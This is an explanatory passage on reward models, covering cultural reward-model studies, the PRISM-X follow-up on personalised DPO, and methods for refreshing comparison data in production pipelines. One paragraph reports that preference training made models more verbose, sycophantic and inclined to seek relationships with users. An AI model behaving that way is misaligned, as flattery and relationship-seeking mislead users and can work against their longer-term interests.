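- *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on subjective judgements of creative writing in English and Chinese. Conventional reward models averaged 52.7%, about the same as guessing. One model designed for mathematics scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry, so it mostly preferred what the labellers rejected.
- *CRISP* (2026) trained reward models on judgements of culturally appropriate behaviour. In best-of-N selection on two cultural benchmarks, they beat all the general reward models tested, including much larger ones.
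- *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) adapts a general reward model separately to PRISM ratings from each of seven countries. It leaves out several other countries because they had too few participants.

None of these studies trains on one country's labels and compares the loss in another country with the loss from having fewer labels. Such an experiment would need the same response pairs and equal numbers of comparisons from both countries.

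### The same people two years later

The PRISM-X participants had all contributed ratings to the original dataset. Kirk and colleagues used those ratings to train two models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one with ordinary DPO on everyone's ratings and one that also learned a representation of each user. Two years after giving the ratings, participants preferred both trained models to the original Llama model, which already had Meta's own preference training, and to a version that received a description of the user in its prompt.

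PRISM contains about 27,000 sets of rated responses, so a useful improvement took far fewer comparisons than the theorems require to estimate θ accurately. The improvement also held despite a considerable shift in responses, since PRISM's raters judged short answers by 21 models from 2023, while participants in the new experiment judged Llama's own answers.

The personalised model did only slightly better than the pooled one, but people may still want different things. The median PRISM participant supplied 19 comparisons, enough to estimate even a single reward gap only to within about 0.46. Pooling reduces sampling error but adds some bias, and with so few labels per person the two effects may nearly cancel.

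Participants' approval also doesn't fully measure what is good for them. Training made the models more verbose, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People rewarded these traits in short conversations but might judge them differently after months of use, in which case preferences would shift even though the users stayed the same.

### Fresh comparisons in production

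Response shift was already a practical concern when Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023. The reward model lost accuracy on responses from newer policies, so Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches to keep it up to date with the current policy's responses.

Liu and colleagues instead refreshed their data over eight rounds. In each round, they trained a reward model, tested it on human-labelled pairs, and searched a pool of public comparisons for pairs similar to those it got wrong. For each error they retrieved up to eight similar pairs. When the model gave the correct choice a probability p, they retrieved only 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a confident correct answer brought in a single pair. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using human-labelled examples as a guide. The process produced about one million comparisons. This method directs labelling towards the reward model's weaknesses,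 but all the responses already existed, so it can't test how the reward model would judge the output of a newly trained policy.

The Qwen team at Alibaba developed WorldPM and uses it as a starting point for reward models in its internal RLHF pipeline. Wang and colleagues report gains of 4% to 8% on in-house evaluations. The pipeline scores responses from the policy being trained, but those scores rest on human judgements of other responses, and an error on a new kind of response persists until someone labels responses of that kind.

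Malik and colleagues advise developers to follow a successful reward model's training recipe with their own base model and prompts, instead of downloading the finished model. Reusing old comparisons this way needs no new labels and corrects a mismatch in base models, but it can't supply judgements about responses missing from the old data.
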